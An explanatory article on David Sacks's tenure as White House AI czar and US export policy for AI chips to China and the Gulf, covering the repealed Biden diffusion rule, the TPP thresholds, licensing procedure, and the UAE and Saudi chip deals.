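# David Sacks and US policy on AI chip exports to China

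## The AI czar's office and the chip export rules in January 2025

David Sacks is an American venture capitalist who served as the White House special adviser for AI and crypto, better known as the AI czar, from January 2025 to March 2026. During that time, the US government loosened many of its limits on AI chip exports. It repealed a rule from the last days of the Biden administration that would have capped exports to most countries, approved large sales to the Gulf states, and reopened the Chinese market to certain chips from Nvidia, the California company that leads the industry. Sacks publicly argued for selling chips widely, but his job gave him no legal power over exports, so understanding his role in the policy requires knowing who held that power and how they used it.

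AI chips are processors that do enormous numbers of simple multiplications at once. AI developers need thousands of them working together to train a model, and more to run the finished model for its users, which engineers call inference. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them.

### The post

Sacks came to government from Silicon Valley. He was chief operating officer of PayPal in its early years, founded the office-messaging company Yammer, which Microsoft bought for $1.2 billion in 2012, and co-founded the investment firm Craft Ventures in 2017. Many people knew him better as a co-host of the podcast *All-In*. In June 2024 he held a fundraiser at his San Francisco home that brought in about $12 million for Donald Trump's campaign. That December Trump, then president-elect, named him to the new post.

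Trump hired Sacks as a special government employee, a category for temporary staff. The Daily Beast reported that this status spared him Senate confirmation and a full financial disclosure. It also let him keep his position at Craft Ventures. The law limits such employees to 130 days of service in any 365-day period, and the Office of Government Ethics counts every day on which they are paid or do more than trivial work. In a letter released by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025) in September 2025, eight members of Congress, all critics of Sacks, calculated that he would have reached the limit on 25 July if he had worked every business day since the inauguration. The White House counted only the days he did the job, which by its account made him a part-time official. Craft Ventures said that he split his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley, and Mitchell (2026), in *David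 Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*, reported that his 130 days were not consecutive. The dispute is hard to settle because no public tally existed when the lawmakers wrote.

Two executive orders that Trump signed on 23 January 2025 gave the AI czar formal duties. One created a science council of up to 24 members, co-chaired by the AI czar and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios (Federal Register, 2025). The council advises the president, and its co-chairs can ask departments for scientific and technical information. The other order gave Sacks, Kratsios and the national security adviser 180 days to produce an AI action plan (Federal Register, 2025). It also told them to look for measures under Biden's 2023 AI order that stood in the way of the new policy, but left it to the departments to suspend or rescind them. Both orders contain a standard clause preserving the legal authority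 of departments and their heads, so the Commerce Department kept its powers over chip exports, while Sacks could advise, draft and persuade.

### Who controls exports

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises the president to regulate exports of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military applications, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the system day to day. The U.S. Code's *Administration of export controls* requires the president to rely on the secretaries of Commerce, Defense, State and Energy, the director of national intelligence and other agency heads as appropriate. The National Security Council, where the president and senior officials settle foreign and defence policy across departments,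 can shape the rules that BIS writes but is not part of the licensing procedure.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can change what leaves the country by rewriting its rules or by deciding applications under the existing ones. It can rewrite the rules very quickly. BIS issued its main chip controls of 2022 and 2023 as interim final rules, which take legal force without a draft for public comment beforehand. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explains that a six-month delay to the 2022 rule would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile. An administration that wants to loosen controls can act just as quickly.

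### How a chip comes under control

A chip needs an export licence if it crosses a technical threshold on the Commerce Control List, BIS's catalogue of restricted goods, and is going to a destination covered by that entry. US rules can apply to Nvidia products made in Taiwan because they cover foreign-made goods with enough American content and some that foreign factories make using American technology. BIS also keeps an Entity List of companies and people who need a licence to receive goods that others might buy without one. Huawei, the Chinese electronics group, has been on it since Trump's first term.

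BIS's first thresholds for AI chips, written in October 2022, covered chips that combined high computing speed with fast connections to other chips, such as Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia responded by cutting the link speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second and selling the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). These chips were legal, but BIS concluded that they offered "nearly comparable" AI training capability, and in October 2023 it rewrote the control around computing speed alone.

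The measure it adopted is total processing performance, or TPP:

**TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, summed over all processing units on the chip**

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate steps (multiplying two numbers and adding a third) the chip can perform each second. The industry counts each step as two operations, so doubling MacTOPS gives the operations per second listed on the manufacturer's datasheet. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each input number. A chip can usually do about twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so multiplying by bit length gives roughly the same result whichever format the manufacturer picks. If the results still differ, BIS uses the highest.

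Nvidia's H20, for example, scores 2,368, less than half the main threshold of 4,800. Wccftech's *NVIDIA's China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* lists the chip at 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which is 74 trillion multiply-accumulate steps, and 2 × 74 × 16 = 2,368. At 8 bits, the datasheet figure is 296 trillion operations per second, and 296 × 8 is also 2,368.

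BIS worried that buyers would get around the 4,800 TPP threshold by using larger numbers of smaller chips, so it added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's processing silicon in square millimetres. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024) gives the H20's density as 2.9. The rules use the two measures in four tests, and export controls apply to any data-centre chip that meets at least one of them.

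| Test in the 2023 rule | TPP | Performance density | The H20 (2,368 and 2.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper tier, by speed | 4,800 or more | any | too slow |
| Upper tier, by density | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | not dense enough |
| Lower tier, by speed | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | too slow, by 32 points |
| Lower tier, by density | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 | not dense enough |

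The margin of 32 points in 2,400, just over 1%, was deliberate. Nvidia announced the H20 in November 2023, weeks after the new rule came out, and the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis described the company as "perfectly straddling the line". The H20 needed no licence, and it also avoided the lower tier, under which a seller to China had to notify BIS 25 days ahead and BIS could object.

The formula leaves out memory. The H20 had 96 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, a fast, stacked type that could move 4 terabytes per second. Inference often depends more on memory than on raw calculation, and SemiAnalysis estimated that one of Nvidia's new chips for China would outperform the H100 by over 20% at running language models. The H20 was therefore weak for training but strong for inference, so people who called it obsolete and people who called it powerful were often talking about different uses.

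The H200 is the best chip in Nvidia's Hopper generation, which also includes the H100 and the H20. It has the same processor as the H100 but more and better memory, according to the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025). The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the controls, puts its processing power at over six times the H20's. Blackwell is the generation after Hopper and was Nvidia's leading product line in 2025; the B30A was a scaled-down Blackwell chip proposed for China. Ascend is Huawei's line of AI chips and the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. Huawei reportedly made 200,000 Ascend 910B chips in 2024, while roughly a million Nvidia chips, most of them slowed-down versions, reached China legally, according to estimates in Epoch AI's *Why China Isn't About to Leap Ahead of the West on Compute*.

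### How the government decides on a licence

For a chip over the line, the exporter applies to BIS. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial* regulations lay down the steps and a deadline for each:

1. BIS has nine days from registering an application to check it. It can approve it, give notice that it intends to refuse, return it, or refer it to other departments.
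2. Defense, State and Energy then have 30 days to recommend approval or refusal. A department that wants to refuse must give its legal grounds, and BIS treats silence as no objection.
3. If the departments disagree, the application goes to an Operating Committee, whose chair decides within 14 days.
4. A department that dislikes the decision has five days to appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy. The appeal must come from a Senate-confirmed official or someone acting in such a post. The committee decides by majority vote within 11 days.
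5. The next appeal, again within five days, must come from the head of the department. It goes to the Export Administration Review Board, which the commerce secretary chairs and which votes within 11 days.
6. A department that loses there has five days to take the matter to the president.

These add up to exactly 90 days, the limit in the regulations, not counting time BIS spends checking on a buyer or negotiating conditions with the applicant. None of the steps involves the AI czar. Commerce has the most power in the process, since its officials run it and the other departments must object in writing, with reasons, to stop a licence. Defense and State have the most obvious stake in chip cases, because BIS controls these chips for reasons of "regional stability", which both departments deal with. The president doesn't have to wait for step six, because the statute gives him the authority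 and he can tell the commerce secretary at the outset what policy he wants.

The outcome of a licence application depends mostly on the standard that officials apply. Under case-by-case review, they weigh each application on its merits. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless there is a strong reason not to, which some lawyers regard as an effective ban. The 2023 rule set a presumption of denial for China and other countries under a US arms embargo. It also extended the licence requirement to dozens of other countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, because BIS feared that chips would pass through them to China. Applications for those countries faced a presumption of approval, unless the buyer had its headquarters or a parent company in China or another embargoed country. Remote use of chips was harder to control. BIS knew that Chinese companies were using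 data centres abroad, and in 2023 it asked for comments on how to police cloud providers whose customers might be training large models.

In January 2025 Nvidia could sell H20s to China without a license, but had almost no prospect of selling H200s or Blackwells there. On 15 January BIS added the diffusion rule, which sorted countries into three tiers for chip exports. Trump took office five days later.

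### The two camps

Few people in this debate wanted China to win in AI, but they disagreed about whether selling it chips would make that more likely. Supporters of strict controls held that China could not make enough good chips, that American sales would make up the shortfall, and that some of the computing power would end up serving the Chinese military. Those who favoured wider sales held that the controls cost American companies revenue and gave Chinese companies a reason to build substitutes, whereas customers who kept using American chips would stay dependent on them. The Congressional Research Service notes that Beijing set itself the goal of a world-leading chip industry in 2014, years before the controls. This weakens the claim that the controls created China's drive for self-reliance, though they may still have sped it up.

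On 20 January 2025, the day of the inauguration, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones on reasoning problems and had reportedly cost far less to develop. Advocates of wider chip sales took it as proof that the controls had failed, or had even led Chinese engineers to do more with less. Supporters of strict controls answered that DeepSeek had relied on Nvidia's chips and would have gone further with more of them. DeepSeek used H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until the October 2023 rule restricted them. R1 therefore showed that the 2022 rule still allowed sales of useful chips, but it supported neither side as much as each supposed, because it was rather weak evidence about whether the tighter rule that Trump inherited was working.

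## The repeal of the Biden diffusion rule and what took its place

The diffusion rule, officially the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, was the Biden administration's attempt to regulate AI chip exports worldwide under one system. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published it in the administration's last week and gave exporters 120 days to comply with most of it, according to the bureau's *Advanced Compute Resources*. The main deadline was therefore 15 May 2025, four months into Trump's term. The Trump administration dropped the rule two days before the deadline and never enforced it.

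### How the rule would have worked

The diffusion rule extended the 2023 licence requirement to every country, then relaxed it according to where the buyer was, as Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* explains.

| Tier | Countries | Treatment of large orders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 close allies, including Britain, Japan and South Korea | No licence needed for companies based there |
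| 2 | Most of the world | Presumption of approval up to a national cap, refusal above it |
| 3 | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and other embargoed countries | Presumption of denial |

Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* puts the number of countries under a cap at about 120. Poland was one of them, despite belonging to NATO. Like every Tier 2 country, it had an allowance of 790 million TPP (total processing performance) for 2025 to 2027 combined. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800 TPP, so Poland could have imported about 50,000 of them, roughly half the number that Elon Musk's company xAI had running in its Memphis data centre by late 2024. Because BIS set the cap in processing power, newer chips would have used it up faster. Nvidia's Blackwell B200 scores about 36,000 TPP, so Poland could have imported only about 22,000 of those.

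Poland as a whole could have ended up with far more than 50,000 H100s, because several kinds of import did not count towards the cap:

- **Small orders.** A company could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence.
- **Trusted operators from the US and Tier 1.** A large cloud company could apply once for approval and then build in many countries without a licence for each shipment. It had to meet US security standards, keep no more than 25% of its AI computing power outside the US and Tier 1, and put no more than 7% in any one Tier 2 country. An American operator also had to keep at least half at home. A company with the equivalent of a million H100s could therefore have put 70,000 of them in Poland.
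- **Trusted operators from Tier 2.** A Polish company that met the security standards could have built up to about 320,000 H100s' worth in Poland by the end of 2027.

A Tier 2 government could also double its cap, to about 100,000 H100s, by signing an agreement with Washington on security and export controls.

The rule also controlled exports of model weights, the numbers a model acquires in training. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. BIS created a new category, 4E091, for the weights of closed models (those with unpublished weights) trained with at least 10^26 operations. Sending these weights abroad would have required a licence, with exemptions for companies based in the US or Tier 1.

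### The Biden officials' reasons and Sacks's objections

According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, the rule was mainly meant to keep adversaries from getting what they needed to train advanced AI and to keep most AI data centres in the United States and allied countries. BIS already restricted direct sales to China, so the new limits targeted resale and rental through third countries. Biden officials also saw the caps as leverage, since a country or company that wanted more chips would have to accept American security standards.

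Sacks attacked the rule in a post on X on 9 May, in a speech in Riyadh on 13 May and in later interviews. He argued that it restricted friendly countries, would push them towards Huawei, and made the spread of American technology depend on Washington's permission.

Sacks was right that the rule restricted friendly countries. Besides Poland, Tier 2 included Israel, India and Switzerland. But most buyers in those countries would never have come near the limits, and American cloud companies could have built data centres there under the trusted-operator scheme. The rule would have restricted governments and local companies most if they wanted to own large data centres, as several Gulf states were planning to do.

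The argument about Huawei depended on the company having chips to export. Its output in 2024 was small, and Chinese buyers wanted more chips than they could get, so few Tier 2 countries could have switched to Huawei in 2025. The risk was more serious over five or ten years, because a country that felt rationed might have planned its next data centres around another supplier.

Sacks's point about permission was literally true, because the rule applied a licence requirement worldwide. Biden's officials would have replied that the rule also set out in advance how much each country could buy and how it could get more.

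Sacks was one of many opponents of the rule. Nvidia and other companies had publicly opposed it as soon as Biden's officials announced it, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025), and foreign governments protested too. The Commerce Department had also condemned the rule publicly on 7 May, two days before Sacks's post, calling it "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promising a "much simpler rule" in its place.

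### What the Commerce Department did in May 2025

Sacks told an investment forum in Riyadh on 13 May, during Trump's tour of the Gulf, that the administration would repeal the rule. The Commerce Department announced in a press release the same day that it had told its enforcement staff to ignore the rule and would publish a formal repeal and a replacement later. Earlier controls, including those on China, Russia and some Middle Eastern countries, stayed in force, as Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* points out.

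BIS released three guidance documents alongside the announcement, which Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) lists.

The first dealt with Huawei's Ascend chips. US law forbids people to deal in goods they know were made or shipped in breach of export controls, and BIS believed Huawei had probably used American technology without a licence to make the chips. The Commerce Department initially announced that using them "anywhere in the world" would violate US controls. It soon softened this to a warning that using them "risks violating" the controls, the wording in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. The change mattered to foreign companies because the original wording would have put every Ascend user in breach of US law, including those in China.

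In the second document, BIS warned exporters and cloud companies that they might need a licence if they knew that an AI model trained for a Chinese customer would serve military intelligence or help to develop weapons of mass destruction. The warning did not cover ordinary commercial training, and a cloud company that knew little about its customers' plans faced little legal risk.

The third was a list of warning signs that a buyer might be diverting chips. BIS told sellers to check, for instance, whether a customer's data centre had enough power and cooling to run the chips it had ordered. This advice helps honest sellers, but it does not limit how many chips a country can import or require anyone to apply for a licence.

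### Eighteen months to a formal repeal

The Commerce Department took until November 2026 to remove the diffusion rule from the Code of Federal Regulations. In the meantime, officials did not apply it.

According to the law firm Pillsbury, Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), in November 2025 whether the department could suspend a rule this way. The Congressional Review Act requires agencies to send new rules to Congress, which can vote them down. The department told GAO that its press release was only the first step in a longer process and described how it meant to use its enforcement staff. In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), GAO agreed that the planned repeal was not yet final. But it concluded that the order not to enforce was itself a rule, because it freed every exporter from obligations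 that were still law, and that the department should have sent it to Congress. GAO cannot make an agency enforce a rule, so exporters noticed no change.

The administration had tried to complete the repeal earlier that year. On 26 February 2026, BIS sent the White House a final rule for review called "AI Action Plan Implementation", which it had described as repealing parts of the diffusion rule and creating a "more streamlined framework" for exports. BIS withdrew the rule about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). By the middle of the year it was aiming for the end of September, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), but it missed that date too.

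The Bureau of Industry and Security formally repealed the diffusion rule on 19 November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It abolished the tiers, most of the exemptions and the control on model weights. It kept a few provisions, notably the worldwide reach of US controls over chips that foreign factories make with American technology. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that companies had been unsure since May 2025 whether such provisions were still valid.

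It is debatable whether the new rule counts as the promised replacement. It restricts the renting of chips to Chinese companies and requires licences for five more countries, but it does not set terms for the rest of the world. BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. Sacks had left the AI czar's post eight months earlier. By December 2026 no one had issued the simple worldwide framework that the Commerce Department had promised while he was in office.

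### The AI Action Plan and the export programme

The administration focused more on promoting exports. The White House published its AI action plan on 23 July 2025, one day after the deadline in Trump's January order. The plan carries the names of Sacks, Kratsios and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and acting national security adviser. Trump presented it at an event that Sacks's podcast, *All-In*, co-hosted.

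The plan recommends both promoting exports and tightening controls on them. It calls for selling the full American AI stack "to all countries willing to join America's AI alliance", which was close to what Sacks had said in Riyadh. It also recommends that the government look into chips that can report their location, check more often on how foreign buyers use their chips, and close gaps in the controls on parts for chip-making machines. Supporters of strict controls could endorse most of these control measures.

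Trump acted on the sales half at the same event by signing Executive Order 14320, which required the commerce secretary to set up an American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies would propose packages of hardware, data systems, models, cybersecurity and applications, and the government would support the best ones with loans, guarantees and technical help, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (2025). The packages still had to comply with export controls, so the programme did not open any market that a licence requirement had closed. The plan and the public argument for it reflect Sacks's influence, but the order put the Commerce Department in charge of the programme.

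The department launched the programme on 21 October 2025, the order's 90-day deadline, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*. It did not start taking proposals until 1 April 2026, the month after Sacks stepped down. The International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026) reports 78 applications by the closing date of 30 June. Commerce official David Fogel said this was three times what the department had expected. Officials also worried that they had too few staff for the work, according to the news agency IANS in *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026).

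The department picked its first 33 packages on 16 November 2026, almost 16 months after Trump signed the order. American diplomats now offer them to foreign governments and companies from what officials call a menu. Stan (2026) reports in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* that a chosen group gets faster export reviews, priority for federal financing and help from US officials in talks with foreign governments. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the term US agencies now use for AI under a later executive order.) Salesforce, for example, is offering its cloud platform, data-management software and AI agents. In a second phase, which opened on 30 November, companies can seek support for a single deal without offering a full stack. This is a considerable retreat from the original idea that a country buying the whole American system would find it hard to leave.

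An approved package may not lead to a sale, and even a sale would not prove that the programme had made a difference. In *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (June 2026) warned that the government could end up approving deals that companies would have made anyway. They wanted the government to use the programme as a tool of foreign policy. Judging the programme fairly would require cases in which American support won over a buyer that was leaning towards a Chinese supplier. It is too early for many such cases to exist, because the first packages were approved less than three weeks before this account ends.

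### The gaps that were still open in 2026

Supporters of strict controls predicted that, without the diffusion rule, chips would leak to China through third countries and Chinese companies would rent chips they could not import. Sacks played down the danger of smuggling. In June 2025 he told a conference in Washington that AI chips sit in server racks that are eight feet tall and weigh two tons, so an inspector could simply go and count them.

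That is a good answer for a large data centre with a known owner, but a much weaker one for chips that pass through several small resellers before anyone installs them. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, complained in September 2025 that the government mostly investigated violations after the fact, while buyers evaded the controls through smuggling, shell companies and shipments through third countries. It also described BIS as chronically short of staff and money (CNAS, 2025). Congress has since given the bureau an extra $44 million for enforcement and related work, and BIS has asked for another $215 million, enough to more than double its enforcement team. Yet BIS added no one to the Entity List in the first half of 2026, a period Miller & Chevalier call unusually quiet.

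Counting racks in a data centre does not stop Chinese companies from renting the chips inside, because rented chips never move. Under the older controls, a Chinese company needed a licence to put advanced chips in its own data centre in Malaysia. But if a Malaysian company bought the same chips and rented them to a Chinese company, generally neither company needed a licence. The US government did not move to close this gap until November 2026.

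By then the administration had accepted part of the critics' argument. BIS wrote in the November rule that Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil presented "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and began requiring licences for advanced chips going there. All five had been in Biden's Tier 2. American companies operating in these countries are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements, much as trusted operators would have been under the diffusion rule.

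This does not prove that the repeal caused the leaks. Sellers could already ship to those five countries without a licence before 2025, so the repeal left that gap open. The diffusion rule would have narrowed the gap without closing it, since a smuggler with ten shell companies could have tried to order 1,700 H100s a year through each without a licence. Because the rule never operated, nobody can say how many chips it would have kept out of China or how many legitimate customers it would have driven away.

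The general control on model weights is also gone, and no other general control has replaced it. Instead, the government has issued an export directive on models made by one AI company, Anthropic. A legal analysis in Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy, called the breadth of that order unprecedented.

Individual agreements have similarly replaced the tiers for chips. The largest early ones were with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates in 2025. In November 2026 Qatar signed one that allows it to import tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced chips, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Such a deal can be far more generous than a Tier 2 cap, and the government can fit the security terms to the buyer. But Qatar still needed US permission, a requirement that was one of Sacks's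 main complaints about the diffusion rule, and other countries cannot look up what they would have to offer for the same treatment. Another article in Just Security argues that the US move away from a rules-based export system is leading India to hedge against relying too heavily on US technology. Sacks had warned that the diffusion rule would have that kind of effect on friendly countries.

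## The Gulf chip deals, May to November 2025

Trump's tour of the Gulf in May 2025 produced the first of these individual agreements. In three days, companies and officials announced data centres in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) that would need hundreds of thousands of Nvidia's best chips. Sacks helped to negotiate the Emirati agreement and defended both in public. The main export licences came six months later and covered a small part of the announced plans. At the end of 2026, most of the building work was still to be done.

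### What the companies and governments announced

The Saudi deals centred on Humain, a new AI company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. Nvidia promised it 18,000 chips for a planned 500-megawatt data centre, according to Axios' *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home*. Nvidia's rival AMD announced a $10 billion partnership with Humain, and Amazon and Humain agreed to invest more than $5 billion together. According to *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025), the Nvidia chips were GB300s, a Blackwell model, and Nvidia and Humain hoped to install hundreds of thousands of them over five years.

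Planners measure data centres by the electricity they draw. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, estimates that one gigawatt can power roughly 500,000 chips. At that rate, Humain's first 18,000 chips would have used about 36 of the 500 megawatts.

Two days later, in Abu Dhabi, Trump and the Emirati president unveiled plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus, the largest outside the United States. G42, the UAE's leading AI company, would build and run it with American partners, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, involves OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank. The two governments promised to reserve the computing power for large American cloud companies and other approved providers, and to tighten checks on who used it.

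The best-known figure, 500,000 chips a year, comes from press reports about a preliminary agreement between the US and UAE governments. G42 would get 100,000 of these, and American companies building in the UAE would get 400,000. In one year, G42 would have received more than four times the number of Blackwell B200s that the diffusion rule's national cap allowed a Tier 2 country over three years. The American companies' share departed less from the rule, which would also have let approved American operators build there, within percentage limits.

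### From announcements to chips

The chip exports still needed a licence. The Commerce Department told Axios during Trump's trip that it would have to approve any such deals. When Chavez reviewed the deals five months later, no one had disclosed a licence for Humain's first 18,000 chips, and negotiators were still working out the security terms for the Abu Dhabi campus.

On 19 November 2025, while the Saudi crown prince was visiting Washington, the U.S. Department of Commerce allowed G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each, according to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Humain had announced plans earlier that day to buy 600,000 chips. Both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the Middle East Institute urged the department to publish. Each company's 35,000 chips would need about 70 megawatts of power, by the institute's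 ratio.

The UAE gained much more in July 2026, four months after Sacks left his post. BIS dropped the licence requirement for chips going to UAE government agencies, G42, its subsidiary Core42 and eight American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. The rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), sets no annual limit on their purchases. The exemption for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027, and they will have to apply for a new one unless they have become US companies by then. Other companies in the UAE still need a licence.

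| Stage | Saudi Arabia | UAE |
|---|---|---|
| Announced, May 2025 | 18,000 GB300s for Humain, with many more to follow | Five-gigawatt campus; reportedly up to 500,000 chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 |
| Licensed, November 2025 | Up to 35,000 GB300s for Humain | Up to 35,000 GB300s for G42 |
| Rule change, July 2026 | None | No licence needed for the government, G42 or eight American companies |
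| Position in late 2026 | Humain planning to install about 27,000 chips, starting in the last quarter | First 200 megawatts of buildings complete, commissioning under way |

The Saudi plan in the last row dates from October 2026, when Humain and Nvidia expected large deployments to begin only in mid-2027, according to Hancock (2026) in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk*. In Abu Dhabi, G42's data-centre company Khazna announced in early December that it had finished two buildings, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. The buildings make up 4% of the campus that Trump unveiled and have room for about 100,000 chips by the Middle East Institute's ratio, but their completion doesn't show how many chips are inside.

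### Sacks's part in the negotiations

The most detailed account of the talks is a September 2025 New York Times investigation, available in World Trade Scanner's *Abu Dhabi Gets Nvidia Chips while Trump Co Lands $2bn Crypto Investment*. The reporters interviewed more than 75 people, many of them anonymously. The investigation is one of a group of articles that won the paper's staff a prize for investigative reporting, according to The Pulitzer Prizes' *Staff of The New York Times*.

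At the start of 2025 the administration had not decided to sell more chips to the Gulf. David Feith, the senior director for technology at the National Security Council, wanted to restrict foreign access to the most advanced chips for at least a year. In early April Trump fired Feith and five other council officials after a meeting with the activist Laura Loomer. Loomer said her opposition to Feith had nothing to do with the chip talks.

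After Feith left, Sacks became a key figure in the negotiations. He took part under a White House ethics waiver that covered his investments. In meetings from late April onwards, including one with Emirati diplomats, he argued that chip sales to the Middle East should be effectively unlimited with suitable safeguards.

In early May US officials received a proposal to raise the UAE's allowance from about 100,000 chips a year to 500,000. Several senior officials tried to block it or toughen the terms. They wanted the UAE to guarantee first that it would cancel military exercises with China or stop sharing technology with Chinese companies. Sacks answered that the deal could fail if the US demanded more, and that the two sides could work out security guarantees afterwards. Steve Witkoff, Trump's Middle East envoy, pressed colleagues to finish before the president's trip, and by mid-May he and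 Sacks had prevailed.

If the Times is right, Sacks helped shape the policy as well as promote it, arguing for the larger number of chips and against attaching conditions in advance. But he prevailed only after Trump had removed the main organiser of the opposition, and with Witkoff on the same side. His visible contribution to the Saudi deals was to argue for them publicly in Riyadh, and there is less evidence of what he did in private.

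### Would the Gulf have turned to China?

Sacks argued mainly that the Gulf states would build AI data centres with or without the United States. On a podcast in May he asked whether Americans wanted these countries to be the "piggy bank" for American AI or for Chinese AI. In Riyadh he said the way to win was to build the "biggest partner ecosystem", according to Bisnow, a property news site.

This was as weak an argument about chips in 2025 as his warning that the diffusion rule would push countries towards Huawei. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, pointed out that each chip China sent to the Gulf would have left one fewer for use at home. The argument is stronger when applied to money, because Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who controls G42 and is the UAE's national security adviser, oversees $1.5 trillion of Emirati sovereign wealth. He could have invested some of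 it in Chinese AI companies without buying any Huawei chips.

However, if the Emiratis had no other supplier of comparable chips, the United States was in a strong position to ask for more, as the dissenting officials argued. Some negotiators complained that Sacks's public enthusiasm had weakened their bargaining position. The White House never made the demands that Sacks thought would lead the UAE to abandon the deal, so nobody knows whether it would have done so.

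### G42's Chinese ties

Officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations worried about G42's ties to China. The company had used Huawei equipment and formed partnerships with Chinese technology companies, and the UAE had held joint exercises with the Chinese military. Alan Estevez, who oversaw export controls under Biden, recalled telling Sheikh Tahnoon that he would have to choose between sharing technology with the United States and sharing it with China.

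G42 cut many of these ties around the time Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024, removing its Huawei equipment and selling its stakes in Chinese technology companies. CFR's *Trump's AI Gamble in the Gulf Reshapes U.S. Tech Strategy* (2025) says Washington forced G42 to remove the Chinese hardware, whereas Chavez calls the removal a voluntary step taken with geopolitics in mind. The difference matters a little because a company can reverse a voluntary step more easily.

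Sacks responded to the remaining doubts by saying that guarantees could wait. Chavez reports that officials expected the licences to ban Chinese technology and staff from the data centres, require activity logs and give the United States inspection rights. Such terms can protect the data centres, but they would not end the UAE's military and economic relationship with China. Jimmy Goodrich, an adviser to the RAND research institute, told Axios that the Gulf states would always keep ties with both the United States and China.

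### Remote access and computing power abroad

Chinese companies might also rent chips in Abu Dhabi, and counting server racks would not prevent this. The agreement partly addressed this risk, because American companies would hold four-fifths of the chips and the two governments had promised to check customers. But American ownership was a limited safeguard on its own. Until the November 2026 rule on renting chips to Chinese companies, protection in the Gulf depended on licence terms and on how strictly each operator vetted its customers. The risk was greatest for the fifth of the chips that G42 would run itself.

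Others objected that the United States was helping to move an important industry abroad. Goodrich compared AI data centres to flat screens and solar panels, which foreign governments had drawn away with subsidies. He also asked how much control Americans would have over computers "sitting thousands of miles away in the desert".

Sacks believed that friendly countries' use of American chips strengthened the United States. The UAE also promised to match its data centres with investment in American ones. BIS cited this commitment again in 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access*. Some independent analysts agreed with Sacks. Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kourabi (2025) argued in SemiAnalysis's *AI Arrives In The Middle East* that the deals would increase the computing power available to the United States and that Washington could manage the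 risks.

Who is right depends on whether American companies are short of electricity or chips. Slow permits and a shortage of grid connections hold up data centres in the United States, while the Gulf has plenty of energy. If electricity is the bottleneck, a campus in Abu Dhabi adds to the computing power American companies can use. If chips are the bottleneck, each chip sent to Abu Dhabi leaves one fewer for sites in the United States, although American companies may still use it.

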